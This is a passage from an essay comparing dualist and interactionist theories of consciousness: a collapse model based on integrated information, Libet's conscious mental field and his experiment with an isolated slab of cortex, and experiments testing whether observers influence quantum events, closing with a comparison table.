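Only this proposal, of the four, borrows a detailed rule for which physical state goes with which experience. It does not need anything to link a mind to a brain, because the experience is a property of the system that collapses. In collapse theories of this family, matter usually gains a little energy, but at a rate physicists can calculate.

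An experiment could also show that the theory is false. If a quantum computer contained parts whose interactions gave it a substantial phi, an experimenter could put it into a superposition of states that differ in phi and measure how long the interference lasted. If it lasted longer than the equation allows for a given λ, the theory would be false for that value. *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model* (2023) considers the smallest system that integrated information theory counts as conscious, two units that keep copying each other's state, and describes a circuit that would put it into such a superposition. Because this system's phi is so small, the interference could last a long time even if the theory is true, so the experiment would rule out only large values of λ. In 2019 researchers put molecules of about 2,000 atoms into superposition,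 but such experiments barely test the theory, since a molecule presumably has very little phi.

A positive result would still not establish dualism. *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model* (Okon and Sebastián, 2018) proposes a similar theory that is consistent with materialism, because phi is a physical quantity and can cause the collapse on its own. The theory also doesn't give experience the influence that most interactionists want, although Carroll compares collapse, on a dualist reading, to a modern version of Descartes's pineal gland. When a brain collapses between "red" and "crimson", experience makes it definite that the woman says one word or the other, but the ordinary quantum odds still apply, so "red" becomes no more likely. Decoherence has also removed nearly all the interference in a warm brain before the collapse, so a recording of her neurons would look the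 same whether or not experience had collapsed anything.

### Libet: a field and an isolated piece of cortex

Libet, best known for experiments on the timing of decisions, proposed in 1994 that the activity of many nerve cells gives rise to a "conscious mental field". The field is what a person experiences as a single scene, and it can affect the cells that produce it. Libet did not think it was an electromagnetic field or any other field known to physics. No instrument could detect it directly, and only the person who had it would know about it.

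Libet designed an experiment to look for the field. Some patients need a piece of cortex removed. Before removing it, the surgeon would cut around and beneath it, leaving the surface blood vessels intact, so that the slab stayed alive with no nerve fibres connecting it to the rest of the brain. The patient would be awake, and the experimenter would stimulate the slab electrically and ask whether she felt anything. If the slab lay in V1 and she reported a spot of light, the signal could not have reached her speech areas along nerve fibres, and Libet would attribute her report to the field.

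No one appears to have published a report of doing this. The nearest evidence comes from surgeons who treat severe epilepsy in children by disconnecting most of one half of the cortex and leaving it in place with its blood supply. In 2025 Michele Colombo and colleagues reported recordings from ten such patients who were awake. Months or years after the operation, the disconnected cortex produced slow waves like those of deep sleep. Libet had foreseen that an isolated slab might behave this way, and thought experimenters would have to rouse it first. The recordings therefore do not refute him, but they suggest rousing such a slab would be hard.

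A positive result would need careful checking, because the stimulating current could reach cells beyond the cut. Ordinary electric fields can also carry activity across a cut. In 2019 Chia-Chu Chiang and colleagues found that slow waves in slices of mouse hippocampus, a structure involved in memory, could cross a complete cut when the two sides lay close together. Libet's experimenter would have to widen the gap until no ordinary electric field could reach across it. The test also covers only half of the theory. To show that the field acts on cells, an experimenter would have to find that what the patient thought or saw changed the firing in the slab.

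Libet's theory has a clear test but offers almost nothing to calculate with. He did not say which property of nerve cells the field changes, how strongly, how the effect varies with distance, or what makes a field feel like seeing red. The theory accounts for the effects of brain damage fairly well, because a brain that loses cells loses their contribution to the field.

### Looking for the effect of an observer

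A few researchers have tested directly whether minds influence quantum events, though outside the brain. In 2012, Dean Radin and colleagues reported six experiments in which people turned their attention towards or away from a device that sent laser light through two narrow slits. The light forms a striped interference pattern, and the researchers expected attention to weaken it, as measuring the light's path would. Across 250 sessions with 137 people, the pattern weakened very slightly when people focused on the device. It did not change in 250 sessions with nobody present.

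The result has not held up. In 2019 Nicolas Tremblay found that the way the original analysis trimmed extreme values could produce false positives. The same year Jan Walleczek and Nikolaus von Stillfried reported 10,000 trials that they had commissioned Radin's own laboratory to run without knowing which trials were which, and these did not reproduce the effect. Some of the sham trials, which had no observer, showed a significant "effect" about ten times larger than one Radin had reported in 2016.

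Markus Maier and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2018. A generator driven by quantum events chose whether each person saw a pleasant or an unpleasant picture. If observers' wishes bias the outcomes, as Stapp came to believe, pleasant pictures should have appeared more often. The data from 12,571 participants were about ten times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one.

These experiments are evidence against a general power of minds over quantum chance. They are weaker evidence against Eccles and Libet, who claimed only that a mind acts on its own brain. Nobody has yet run a comparable test of that claim.

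| What the account must state | Beck and Eccles | Stapp | Chalmers and McQueen | Libet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What interacts | Psychons and dendrons | A stream of consciousness and large patterns of brain activity | An experience and the quantum state of the system that has it | A conscious field and the cortex |
| Which brain property yields which experience | No rule | No rule | The structure given by integrated information theory | No rule |
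| What an experience changes, and by how much | The chance of vesicle release, by an unstated amount | How long a template lasts, at an unstated rate of questions | The speed of collapse, with one unknown constant | The activity of cells, in an unstated way |
| How the mental side evolves | Not stated | Left free on purpose | It follows the physical state | Not stated |
| What ties this mind to this brain | Each psychon has its dendron, with no reason given | Assumed | Nothing needed | The brain produces the field |
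| Energy and momentum | Supposedly no cost, which is doubtful | Only partly addressed | A small gain that physicists can calculate | Not stated |
| Effects of damage and stimulation | In outline | In outline | Through changes in the structure | Through changes in the field |
| What only this account predicts | Release odds that chemistry cannot explain | Templates that effort holds in place | Interference that fades faster where phi differs | Experience from an isolated slab |
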